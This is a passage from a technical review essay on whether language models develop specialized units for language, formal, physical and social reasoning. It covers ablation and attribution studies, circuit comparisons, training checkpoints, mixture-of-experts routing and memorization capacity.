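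In Béna and Goodman's experiment, both digits were present on every trial, so a unit could not alternate between them. The two small modules together had enough capacity for both digits, so the network could divide the digits between them. In the toy models, the whole network has too few units for all the features, and no second module can represent the rest.

| Experiment | What is scarce | Functions needed together | Result |
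|---|---|---|---|
| Two small modules, two digits | Units in each module | Always | Modules divide the digits |
| Toy models of superposition | Units in the whole network | Rarely | Features share units |
| Five rules with an L1 penalty | Connections | Always | Later weights specialize, early ones stay shared |
| Stories, 8 of 8,192 units active | Activity | A few features at a time | Units respond to specific things |

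Tasks performed on separate trials are closer to the toy models. A network that processes either faces or objects on each trial could use the same units for both tasks, as long as it can distinguish them. A shortage of units would then favor sharing, so the separation in Dobs and colleagues' image networks probably has another cause, such as the tasks requiring different features.

Korznikov and colleagues compared scarce activity with scarce units more directly. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 units to reproduce the outputs of one of their sparse layers, which had 8,192. Each dense unit combined the roles of about 150 sparse units. One, for example, responded in contexts involving body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. Scarce activity had produced specific units when units were plentiful, but fitting the same function into fewer units mixed their roles again.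 The dense layer also had no limit on activity, so the comparison changed two things at once, both of which would be expected to make units less specific.

One result from that comparison seems to contradict the toy models. Sparse units that were often active together overlapped more in the smaller layer than those that rarely were, although sharing should cause the most interference between features that occur together. This may be because the researchers located each sparse unit by averaging the smaller layer's activity over the inputs that activated it. Two units active on many of the same inputs will have similar averages even if the smaller layer represents them separately. Disabling units in the smaller layer and measuring which features are impaired would be a better test.

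## Observations of trained language models

Units or circuits became more specific when Gao and colleagues restricted their models' connections and when Korznikov and colleagues restricted activity. Most language models train without such strict limits. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looks for specialization in six such models, with 24 billion to 123 billion weights each, and reports that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning rely on largely distinct sets of units.

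### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The four domains were chosen because each corresponds to a known network of regions in the human brain. Every task is built from minimal pairs, each consisting of two versions of a question that differ slightly and have different answers.

| Domain | Tasks | Original question and answer | Altered question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | The actresses... *stand* | The actress... *stands* |
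| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 = *3* | 130 − 129 = *1* |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck in the bath *floats* | An iron chain in a pool *sinks* |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition and feels *joyful* | Ali lost it and feels *sad* |

Formal reasoning covers arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs where it answered both versions correctly, and dropped any task where it did so on fewer than 60 percent of pairs. Guessing would get both versions right on 25 percent of pairs.

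### Scoring one unit

A model of this size has between 1.3 million and 2.5 million units in its ordinary (feed-forward) layers, too many to disable one at a time. Han and colleagues therefore used attribution patching, which estimates every unit's contribution from gradients:

attribution of unit *i* = ( *z*ᵢ on the original − *z*ᵢ on the altered version ) × *g*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is the unit's activity, and *g*ᵢ is how much the model's preference for the original answer grows when that activity rises by 1.

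"The keys on the table" needs "are", and "The key on the table" needs "is". If a unit has an activity of 3.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each increase of 1 in activity adds 0.2 to the model's preference for "are", the unit's attribution is (3.0 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.5. Replacing the unit's "keys" activity with its "key" activity while the model reads "keys" would therefore lower the preference for "are" by about 0.5. This is an estimate because it assumes that the preference changes linearly with the unit's activity.

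A unit that detects the plural but has no influence on the verb scores zero, because its gradient is zero. A unit that is equally active for both versions also scores zero, even if the model needs it to answer either one. The method therefore misses units that work the same way for both versions, which are the units that different domains might be expected to share most. It also scores units only at the last token before the answer, so it misses computation at earlier tokens.

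### How much the tasks share

For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1 percent of units with the highest positive scores, which is 1,311 to 2,523 units depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains.

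If each task has 2,000 top units, an overlap of 12.9 percent means that two tasks in the same domain share about 457 of them, and an overlap of 3.0 percent means that two tasks in different domains share about 117. Two random sets of this size would share about two, an overlap of 0.05 percent. Tasks in different domains therefore share about 60 times as many top units as expected by chance, but even for two tasks in the same domain, more than three-quarters of each task's top units are not shared.

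Random sets drawn from the whole model understate the overlap expected by chance, because the top units for all four domains were concentrated in the middle and late layers. If they all lay in the same tenth of the model, chance would produce an overlap of about 0.5 percent, and the observed overlap between domains would still be six times that.

The researchers also grouped the tasks by their overlap, without using the domain labels. The groups matched the four domains well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Because the researchers set the number of groups to four, this result is stronger evidence for the boundaries between the domains than for there being four of them.

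### Disabling the units

To test whether the units matter, Han and colleagues ablated one task's top units while the model performed another task, replacing their activity with what it would have been on the altered version of the second task's question. In a question about a floating duck, for instance, the units would have the activity they have when the object is an iron chain. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not.

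The last column of the table applies the ablation index defined earlier to these drops.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on other domains' tasks | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points | 0.83 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.96 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points | 0.59 |
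| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points | 0.60 |

The evidence is strong for language and formal reasoning but much weaker for social reasoning. Ablating other domains' units lowered scores on the social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half as much as ablating the units of other social tasks, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

Formal reasoning has so many tasks that it accounts for about two-thirds of the within-domain comparisons, which raises the overall averages. If each domain counted equally, the average overlap within domains would be about 11 percent instead of 12.9, and the average drop would be about 19 points instead of 25.9.

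In all six models, overlap was higher within domains (11.1 to 14.2 percent) than across them (2.3 to 3.5 percent).

### Widening the set of units

Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cutoffs because the top 0.1 percent excludes nearly all the units. The last column gives the overlap between two random sets of the same size.

| Units counted | Within domains | Across domains | Random sets |
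|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Separation between domains was statistically significant at every cutoff, but it shrank quickly as the sets of units grew. Although larger sets overlap more by chance, this explains only a small part of the change, since at the 5 percent cutoff the overlap across domains is four times what random sets would give. The units ranked just below the top seem to do work required for many tasks.

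Ablation showed the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, the only model tested at all four cutoffs. Ablating the top 5 percent of units for a domain lowered accuracy by 43.0 points in that domain and 16.6 points in the others. The drop in other domains is hard to reconcile with four self-contained systems. The results are consistent with each domain having a small group of fairly specialized units and drawing on a much larger shared population.

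### Misleading a unit and removing it

Replacing a unit's activity with its activity from the altered question removes information and also pushes the model toward a particular wrong answer. Han and colleagues also set each unit's activity to its average or to zero, again in Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Activity from the altered question | Average activity | Zero |
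|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Formal | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

With the two milder methods, the drop on other domains' tasks never exceeded 0.7 points, so the units were still selective. But the damage was small. The model lost only 3.7 points on physical reasoning with these units silenced, so it can evidently answer most of the questions without them. The larger drops show that the units can influence the answer, but not that the model depends on them.

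In one example, the same model answered a question about how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature, this time with the top 5 percent of a domain's units set to zero. Without its language units, the model gave correct reasoning about the rubber but made grammatical errors. Without its physical reasoning units, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions. This pattern has the form of a double dissociation, but it comes from one question and one model.

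### Vocabulary and shared answers

Tasks in one domain use similar words, which could make their units overlap even if the model did no reasoning. As a check, the tasks were also grouped by the similarity of their prompts. The best of four similarity measures, which compared the meaning of whole sentences, produced groups that matched the domains with a score of 0.39, about half the score for groups based on unit overlap.

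They then predicted the overlap between two tasks from how similar the tasks' prompts were and whether the tasks belonged to the same domain. Domain had an effect whichever measure of similarity they used, but the effect was only 0.14 standard deviations with the measure of sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the three simpler measures. Much of the apparent effect of domain may therefore come from what the questions are about.

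These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. Arithmetic tasks require numbers, several social tasks require emotions, and most of the language tasks depend on a singular or plural form. Because the method uses only the last token before the answer, it could favor units that promote a type of answer. Arithmetic problems written in digits and in words did share units, which is evidence against this explanation for the arithmetic tasks. Prompt format may also contribute to the shared units in other groups, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and three of the social tasks use a similar one.

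GPT-2, an early model with 124 million weights, was another control. It answered both versions correctly on 77 percent of the language pairs but on less than 10 percent of the pairs in each reasoning domain, because it usually gave the same answer to both versions. Its units separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. If the questions or the method alone could create the pattern, GPT-2 should have shown it too.

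That argument has a gap because the method identifies units that respond to the difference between the two versions, and GPT-2 was mostly insensitive to that difference, which left little to identify. GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, was trained on different text and was not trained to follow instructions. A stronger control would be a large model that detects the difference but cannot work out the answer.

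### Units that respond to language

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) selected units with the same procedure from brain scanning that Prince and colleagues used on image networks, but with text instead of pictures. They compared units' responses to 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, then set the most language-selective 1 percent of units to zero in ten models. Given "The quick brown fox", these models produced gibberish, whereas models with a random 1 percent of units set to zero finished the sentence almost normally.

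The same method gave mixed results for reasoning. Units that responded more to hard than to easy arithmetic were especially important for difficult math problems in only three of the ten models. Units for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, passed a similar test in four.

AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that a model without its language units cannot perform any task posed in words, but Han and colleagues found that ablating the language units they identified lowered scores on tasks in other domains by less than half a point. The two teams probably identified different units. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with nonsense, which picks out units that respond to any readable text, and every task needs those. Han and colleagues used minimal pairs, in which both versions are readable, so those units mostly cancel out, leaving the ones that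 handle a particular point of grammar or word meaning.

Another, simpler possible cause of the gibberish is disruption of unusually active units. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a few units in these models are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity tends to select these units, and even a small error in their values can ruin a model. Random sets are a poor control for this problem because they rarely include these units.

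*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests for reasoning on 16 models with 3 billion to 90 billion weights. Ablating the selected units did not harm performance significantly more than ablating random ones. On all three tests of theory of mind, ablating the units chosen for math did more damage than ablating those chosen for theory of mind. The researchers selected the theory-of-mind units using only ten stories of each kind, which may have been too few.

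Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used 100 new examples of each kind and did find units that mattered for theory of mind. They also found suggestive evidence that models use some of the same mechanisms to understand implied meaning, which is part of both language and social reasoning. Han and colleagues' language tasks cover only grammar, word forms and word meanings, so they would not have detected this overlap.

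### Whether language is one domain

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied specialization within language. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they found the 1 percent of units in each of seven models that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. When they split the sentences for a phenomenon in half and repeated the search, 63 to 95 percent of the units were the same.

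Different kinds of agreement, such as between a subject and its verb ("the keys are") and between a determiner and its noun ("these keys"), shared units. Each kind shared 15 to 23 percent of its units with the other kinds, compared with 6 to 8 percent for grammar that does not involve agreement. Phenomena within some other categories, such as quantifiers ("some", "every"), shared almost no units with each other.

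Five of the eight language tasks used by Han and colleagues test agreement, so ten of the 28 pairs of tasks compare one agreement task with another. Three of those ten pairs involve near-identical tests of determiner-noun agreement. The overlap within the language domain may therefore partly reflect a group of units that handle agreement, and a broader choice of tasks might have shown less overlap.

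The seven models also differed greatly in how much they relied on the units. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma.

### Circuits for form and for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues asked whether models handle the form of language separately from its uses. Their form tasks included subject–verb agreement and the plurals of invented words, and the others included recalling capital cities and tracking which object is in which box. For each task in each of five models with 2 billion to 8 billion weights, they found the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85 percent of the model's performance when they replaced all activity outside the circuit with activity from an altered question.

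Circuits were compared by the share of connections they had in common and by how well one task's circuit could perform another task. In the last column, 1 means the circuit performs the other task as well as the full model does.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median performance with the other task's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Both about form | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both about use | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

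The overlap measure showed hardly any division between form and use. The second measure did show one, and clustering the results put the form tasks in a group of their own. But even within a group, a circuit from one task typically recovered only 11 to 14 percent of performance on another, so most of the separation was between individual tasks.

Every feed-forward layer of the model also appeared in every circuit. Han and colleagues' method could not reveal such a shared set of layers, because it keeps only the highest-scoring units. This difference between the methods may explain much of the disagreement between the two teams, although Han and colleagues also used much larger models and divided reasoning into three domains instead of treating it as one.

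*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) is the closest independent test of the separation between language and formal reasoning. The study covered five models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights and controlled the vocabulary of both questions and answers. The models received expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3", written in digits or in words, and had to either calculate the result or spell out the expression. Calculation used similar circuits whether the numbers were digits or words. Spelling out the same expression used a different circuit, so neither the words of the question nor the type of answer explains the arithmetic circuit.

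Circuits for arithmetic overlapped little with circuits for grammar and performed poorly on grammar tasks. A second comparison, meant to find common ground, used the tasks of choosing which part of an expression to calculate first and identifying which words in a sentence belong together. Neither task's circuit could perform the other task.

That experiment also raises doubts about whether formal reasoning is a single domain. The circuit for choosing what to calculate first did not group consistently with the other arithmetic circuits, although people must make that choice to do the calculation. Kisako and colleagues also warn that low overlap between circuits does not prove they are independent, because a few shared connections can account for much of the performance on several tasks.

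All these researchers chose their categories in advance, often from brain research. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so their claim that the models mirror the brain depends partly on an untested assignment of tasks to brain networks. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a method that needs no list of domains, because it sorts all of a model's neurons into modules and finds each module's topics at the same time. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* also reports distinct clusters, but finds that models lack the highly localized specialization of some biological systems.

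### What finished models cannot reveal about causes

Han and colleagues compare their result to the evolution of wings in both bats and birds. If brains and language models developed the same organization independently, it may be a general solution to the problems they face. The comparison is inexact because the models learned from text that people wrote. That text already separates subjects such as code and gossip to some extent, so a model could learn divisions that a different body of text would not produce.

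They suggest that separate units prevent interference between different kinds of reasoning, and argue that saving energy cannot be the reason because training does not penalize activity. They did not measure interference or train a model under conditions that would increase or reduce it, and ablating units in a finished model cannot substitute for either.

The agreement among the six models does not identify a cause, because all six are transformers trained on large, mixed bodies of text and then trained further to follow instructions. Han and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this later training leaves circuits mostly unchanged, but did not repeat their analysis on models that had only been pretrained. Hanna and colleagues used such models and found weaker separation, but their models were also smaller and their method was different, so comparing the two studies does not show whether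 instruction training contributes to the separation.

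## Observations of language models during training

Han and colleagues measured models only after training, so they could not tell when the separate groups of units formed. Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can repeat a measurement on each checkpoint to see whether specialization exists before training, appears together with a skill or develops later. This order narrows down the possible causes, because learning cannot explain a separation that exists at the start, and a model that learns a skill long before the separation appears did not need the separation to learn it.

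### The first 165 steps of a small model

Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained a model with 410 million weights from random initialization and applied Han and colleagues' attribution method at every step. The analysis covers roughly the first 165 steps, each using about 2.1 million tokens. The total, about 350 million tokens, is about 0.1 percent of the number used to train public models of this design.

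They used 14 tasks from Han and colleagues' set: eight on language, four on physical reasoning and two on social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 1 percent of units with the highest scores (983 units), then measured the share of these units that two tasks had in common. Two random sets of this size would share 1 percent of their units on average.

The main result concerns two language tasks in which a noun must match the word before it, one with regular nouns ("these cats") and the other with irregular nouns ("these men"). Before training, when all the weights were random, the two tasks already shared 15.3 percent of their top units, 3.6 times a baseline of 4.2 percent. During training, the overlap rose mostly in two jumps.

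| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First jump | Steps 23–25, up 8.0 points | Steps 18–19, up 6.7 points |
| Second jump | Steps 74–75, up 14.2 points | Steps 79–80, up 15.4 points |

After the second jump in run 2, the tasks shared 53 to 61 percent of their top units. The set of shared units kept changing. Of the 2,303 units that were in it at some point, only 165 were in it at both step 24 and step 80.

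### Why untrained units can overlap

An untrained network cannot do either task, so the overlap at step 0 must come from the questions, the network's design and the scoring method. Much of it probably comes from the last token of the prompt, where the scores measure activity. In both tasks, that token is the word that differs between the two versions of each question, such as "this" or "these". Units that happen to respond very differently to "this" and "these" will tend to score highly on both tasks, even with random weights.

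The same effect may lower the baseline. Li and Li calculated it by pairing each of two tasks with a third agreement task, which has an adjective before the noun ("these tall men"). The first two tasks had about 40 percent of their top units in the first layer, but the third had none. First-layer units in this model receive only the current token, so if the prompt ends with the same adjective in both versions, their activity cannot differ and they score zero. The third task then has no first-layer units to share with the other two.

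When Li and Li inserted a random word or a punctuation mark after "this" or "these", the first-layer units kept their high scores, which is harder to explain this way. The explanation fits this result only if the inserted tokens differed between the two versions. Li and Li say they don't know what causes the pattern.

Even if the 3.6-fold figure is sound, it covers only two nearly identical tasks in one domain, so it does not show that an untrained model separates language from physical or social reasoning. An appendix uses Han and colleagues' measure to give overlaps between domains, apparently at the start and end of the period. The overlap between language and physical reasoning rose from 6 to 18 percent, while the overlap between the two agreement tasks rose from about 7.5 to 37 percent. If these figures are comparable, language and physical reasoning initially overlapped nearly as much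 as the two agreement tasks did, and they shared more units after training began.

### Jumps, learning and interference

The rise in overlap is more certain than the jumps. Both runs show a large, lasting increase, but the measurement is noisy. Around step 115 in run 2, the overlap fell by 15 points and immediately recovered. Li and Li have no explanation for this change, which was as large as the second jump. They also raised the learning rate throughout the period. They argue against the learning rate as the cause because it grew faster than the jumps did, but they did not repeat the training with a different schedule, and only another run could settle the question.

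Li and Li also report that overlap differs from the baseline only in domains the model is learning. The model's error fell on language tasks and stayed nearly flat on physical and social reasoning. At 81 of 85 steps, the physical tasks overlapped with each other about as much as with tasks in other domains. But at steps 19 to 23, around the first jump, the tasks about bouncing and floating shared 40 to 50 percent of their top units, although the model was barely learning either. Because only one domain improved, the experiment provides only one example of overlap increasing alongside learning.

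The evidence for larger models is even weaker. Li and Li say that separate units for physical reasoning first appear in a model with 2.8 billion weights, but they are relaying a result from public checkpoints. They have preregistered their own experiment at that size but have no measurements yet.

The paper's data do not support its conclusion that the division exists before learning and therefore cannot originate in interference between tasks. The interference explanation concerns separation between domains, whereas the overlap at step 0 is sharing within one domain. Interference acts through weight updates during learning, so it could not have had any effect by step 0, but it could later strengthen or erase whatever pattern the random weights produced. The step-0 result is still a reason to measure the overlap in an untrained copy of any model and subtract it before attributing the rest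 to training.

A more relevant measurement compares the two agreement tasks' gradients on their shared units, to see whether the tasks pushed the units' weights in conflicting directions. In run 1, the alignment between the gradients fell below that of random units as the shared group grew, then recovered after some units left the group. In run 2, the dips were much smaller and never significantly below the random level. The runs used different numerical precision and may have differed in other ways, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

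### Experts settle before units

Earlier work covered all of pretraining at wider intervals. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models and tested how well each unit's activity predicted hundreds of distinctions, such as which sense of a word a sentence used or whether a stated fact was true. One was a mixture of experts, in which some layers have many parallel blocks of units (experts) and a learned router chooses which experts process each token. The other was an ordinary transformer, whose units they sorted into comparable groups after training.

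The ranking of experts by how well they predicted each distinction had nearly stopped changing between checkpoints about 15 percent of the way through training. The ranking of individual units took until about 75 percent to settle. Averages over many units vary less than single units, but random groups of the same size settled more slowly than the experts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model first forms a coarse structure and then refines the roles of units within it.

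They also measured untrained models and found no groups. Units for related distinctions overlapped by about 1 percent, the level expected by chance. Li and Li's agreement tasks may have overlapped from the start because they depend on the same few words, whereas most of these distinctions do not.

A model can change little between neighboring checkpoints and still be far from its final arrangement. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model, from 20 billion to about 5 trillion tokens of pretraining. The typical correlation between unit rankings was 0.94 for neighboring checkpoints but only 0.34 for the first and last.

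At each checkpoint, researchers identified the 6.25 percent of units that contributed most to the model's activity on each kind of text, including mathematics, code, medicine and Chinese. After 20 billion tokens, or 0.4 percent of pretraining, two samples of the same kind of text shared 70.5 percent of these units, while samples of different kinds shared 20.8 percent. This gap of about 50 percentage points hardly changed across the 36 checkpoints, including those from later instruction training. The degree of specialization therefore stayed about the same, although the specialized units kept changing. In a second model, OpenMoE, the gap was smaller but also fairly steady, at 30 to 35 points between 200 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens.

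Some of this gap may come from vocabulary. Chinese text and computer code contain different tokens, which could activate different units even in an untrained model. The earliest checkpoint comes too late in training to test this. In finished models, the gap largely remained when Zhou and colleagues counted only tokens that appear in every kind of text. Repeating that test on early checkpoints and on an untrained model would show how much of the gap comes from learning.

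### What stable routing shows

The router's choices also settle early. According to *OLMoE* (2024), up to about 80 percent of the experts chosen for each token 40 percent of the way through pretraining were the same as those chosen at the end. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports that this overlap rose sharply during the first few thousand steps and was above 70 percent in most layers by the midpoint of training.

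Stable routing is weak evidence of specialization by task. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue that routers send tokens to the same experts when the tokens produce similar internal activity, whether or not people would put them in the same domain. In the deeper layers of the models they studied, unrelated inputs activated nearly identical experts. Experts can also change internally while routing stays stable. Zhou and colleagues selected 240 comparisons between neighboring OLMoE checkpoints in which routing had changed little but unit rankings had changed substantially. In 209 of these, the same pattern appeared on new text.

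### Languages that start apart

Specialization can also decrease during training. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, searched checkpoints of BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, for units whose activity indicated that a sentence contained a particular concept, such as "earthquake". They repeated the search with the sentences translated into other languages. The units found for different languages overlapped little early in training. By the end, any two languages shared about a sixth of their top 500 units for a concept, mostly in the middle layers.

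They also set the top 500 units for a concept to their typical activity on Spanish sentences about it, then let the model generate text freely. At step 10,000, the text was mainly in Spanish. At step 400,000, the same procedure produced text about the concept mostly in English, so by then the units influenced the topic without determining the language.

Riemenschneider and Frank's intervention shows that their units can steer the model's text, but not that the model depends on them. This evidence is useful because units that respond more to one language may have little effect specific to that language. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) describes a test in which intervening on such units had almost no language-specific effect.

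They suggest that limited capacity forces the model to merge its separate representations, but they did not vary capacity while holding the rest of training fixed. In the untrained model, the units that best predicted concepts were concentrated in the first layer. They attribute this concentration to sentences about the same concept sharing words, which supports the view that Li and Li's initial overlap also comes from words in the prompts.

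### Whether specialization comes before competence

Units in a language model may specialize in a kind of text long before the model can do the corresponding tasks. OLMoE had separate top units for mathematics after 20 billion tokens. Another small open model, OLMo-2-1B, could answer only 2 percent of addition problems after about 4 trillion tokens, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Its score rose to 37 percent in a short final training phase on selected data. This comparison only suggests a gap between specialization and competence, because the two were measured in different models.

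The order is less clear for language. The model examined in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) began producing well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens into training. If OLMoE learned at a similar rate, it could already write grammatically at its first available checkpoint.

Studies of attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, link specialization more directly to particular skills. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that in three models with about a billion weights, heads that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it form within the first 0.3 to 2 percent of pretraining.

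*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested OLMo-2 models on a task in which some labels appeared twice and others only once. At the first checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens, the smaller model could already copy a repeated label, and ablating 16 heads removed its preference for the correct one. Only later, between 315 and 839 billion tokens, did it learn to withhold a label when none had been repeated. It never learned the last step, finding the right label from a single earlier use. The parts of the circuit appeared in the order in which they depend on one another.

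A specialized part can also help a model acquire a skill. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites an experiment on models trained to fill in missing words, in which some attention heads learned to link grammatically related words before the models acquired a related language skill. When researchers suppressed this pattern during training, they delayed the skill. This intervention is stronger evidence that the pattern helps models acquire the skill than the order of events alone.

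Specialization continues to change after a skill appears. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), early in training, one head in a small model seemed responsible for predicting "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", but a different head had taken over by the end. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that many of the heads that represent which task a prompt calls for began as copying heads. It found none that changed in the opposite direction.

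Specialized parts for narrow skills appear with the skill or shortly before it, and the work may later shift to other parts of the model. It is still unknown whether the broad separation between language and different kinds of reasoning appears before, with or after competence at those tasks. The earlier comparison with GPT-2 is weak evidence that competence matters, but it doesn't show which came first. A direct test would repeat Han and colleagues' ablations on checkpoints of one large model, starting before it can solve the reasoning tasks.

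## Whether web-text pretraining meets the conditions

In most of the small experiments, researchers chose the tasks, gave each one its own outputs and set limits on units, connections or activity. Developers who pretrain a language model choose a body of text, a network design and an optimizer, usually without specialization in mind. Their choices meet only some of the conditions that produced specialization in small networks.

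### Separable tasks

Tasks were easy to tell apart in the small experiments. Dobs and colleagues' face and object tasks shared no pictures or labels, and Shi and colleagues gave each arithmetic rule its own block of outputs. Web text is not divided into tasks this way. Recent open training sets often come entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and have no summary of their contents.

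In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) labeled 200 billion tokens of web pages by topic and format, using 24 topics, such as health, and 24 formats, such as tutorials. They measured how much a page's topic reveals about its format, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and found a value of about 0.10. A few pairs, such as software development and documentation, often occurred together, but most topics and formats combined almost independently.

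The two labels also had largely separate effects on training. Choosing a better mix of topics raised a model's average accuracy on nine tests from 51.6 to 53.7 percent, and choosing a better mix of formats raised it from 51.6 to 53.4 percent. Doing both raised it to 54.6 percent, a gain about three-quarters as large as the two separate gains combined.

However, topic and format labels apply to whole pages, so they cannot show how often a single sentence requires several skills. For example, to continue "Ana had twelve cookies, gave her brother five, and was annoyed when he asked for eight more, because she", a model may need grammar, subtraction and some idea of why people get annoyed.

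The model also has only one output layer, which scores every possible next token whatever the subject. The token "7" can complete a sum, a date or a football result, so units that serve arithmetic, history and sport must all be able to raise that token's score. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared the gradients from different test datasets and found that answer format affected them more than task did throughout pretraining. Datasets with the same format, such as a single letter, had similar gradients even when their subjects differed, while datasets with different formats had nearly orthogonal gradients. A division by subject or by type of reasoning may therefore miss some of the divisions that most affect gradient descent.

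### Whether skills are range independent

Dorrell and colleagues proved that separate units can be the most efficient code even for correlated variables, provided the variables' extreme values occur in every combination. Two skills meet this condition if some text needs both, some needs only the first, some only the second, and some neither. Most pairs of skills probably meet it in a collection of trillions of tokens.

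Their cost formula also shows how strongly the condition favors separation. Let *s*₁ be 1 at positions in the text that need skill 1 and 0 elsewhere, and define *s*₂ in the same way for skill 2. A unit that carries *s*₁ + *s*₂ never falls below zero, so it needs no offset. Its average squared activity is

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + 2*q*

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of positions that need each skill and *q* is the share that needs both. Two separate units cost *p*₁ + *p*₂, so mixing adds 2*q*. If each skill is needed at 1 percent of positions:

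| How the skills occur | Cost of separate units | Cost of a mixed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Independently | 0.0200 | 0.0202 |
| Together half the time | 0.0200 | 0.0300 |

Two rare, independent skills are range independent, but mixing them raises the activity penalty by only 1 percent. A larger body of text does not change this, because the increase depends on the share of positions that need both skills, not the number of such positions. The pressure to separate is greater for skills that often occur together, such as language and almost any other skill. This calculation assumes a linear code and a penalty on activity, but language models have no such penalty.

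### Scarce capacity

A shortage of units caused the modules in Béna and Goodman's networks to specialize, but in toy models of superposition it caused features to share units. Which effect occurs in a language model depends on the model's capacity and what competes for it.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it. The amount memorized leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83.

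Other methods give lower estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per weight for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures about 0.78 for random labels.

Even the highest estimate of storage capacity is tiny compared with the training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a 2024 model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per weight. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports an error equivalent to about 2.9 bits per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Memorizing the details that such a model fails to predict would take roughly 1,500 times the available storage.

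General rules take much less space to store than details. A table of all sums of two-digit numbers has thousands of entries, while the procedure for adding them is short. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more real text than the models could memorize, the models memorized less about individual passages and learned more reusable patterns. Several tasks can use the same pattern, so limited capacity can lead to more sharing between tasks.

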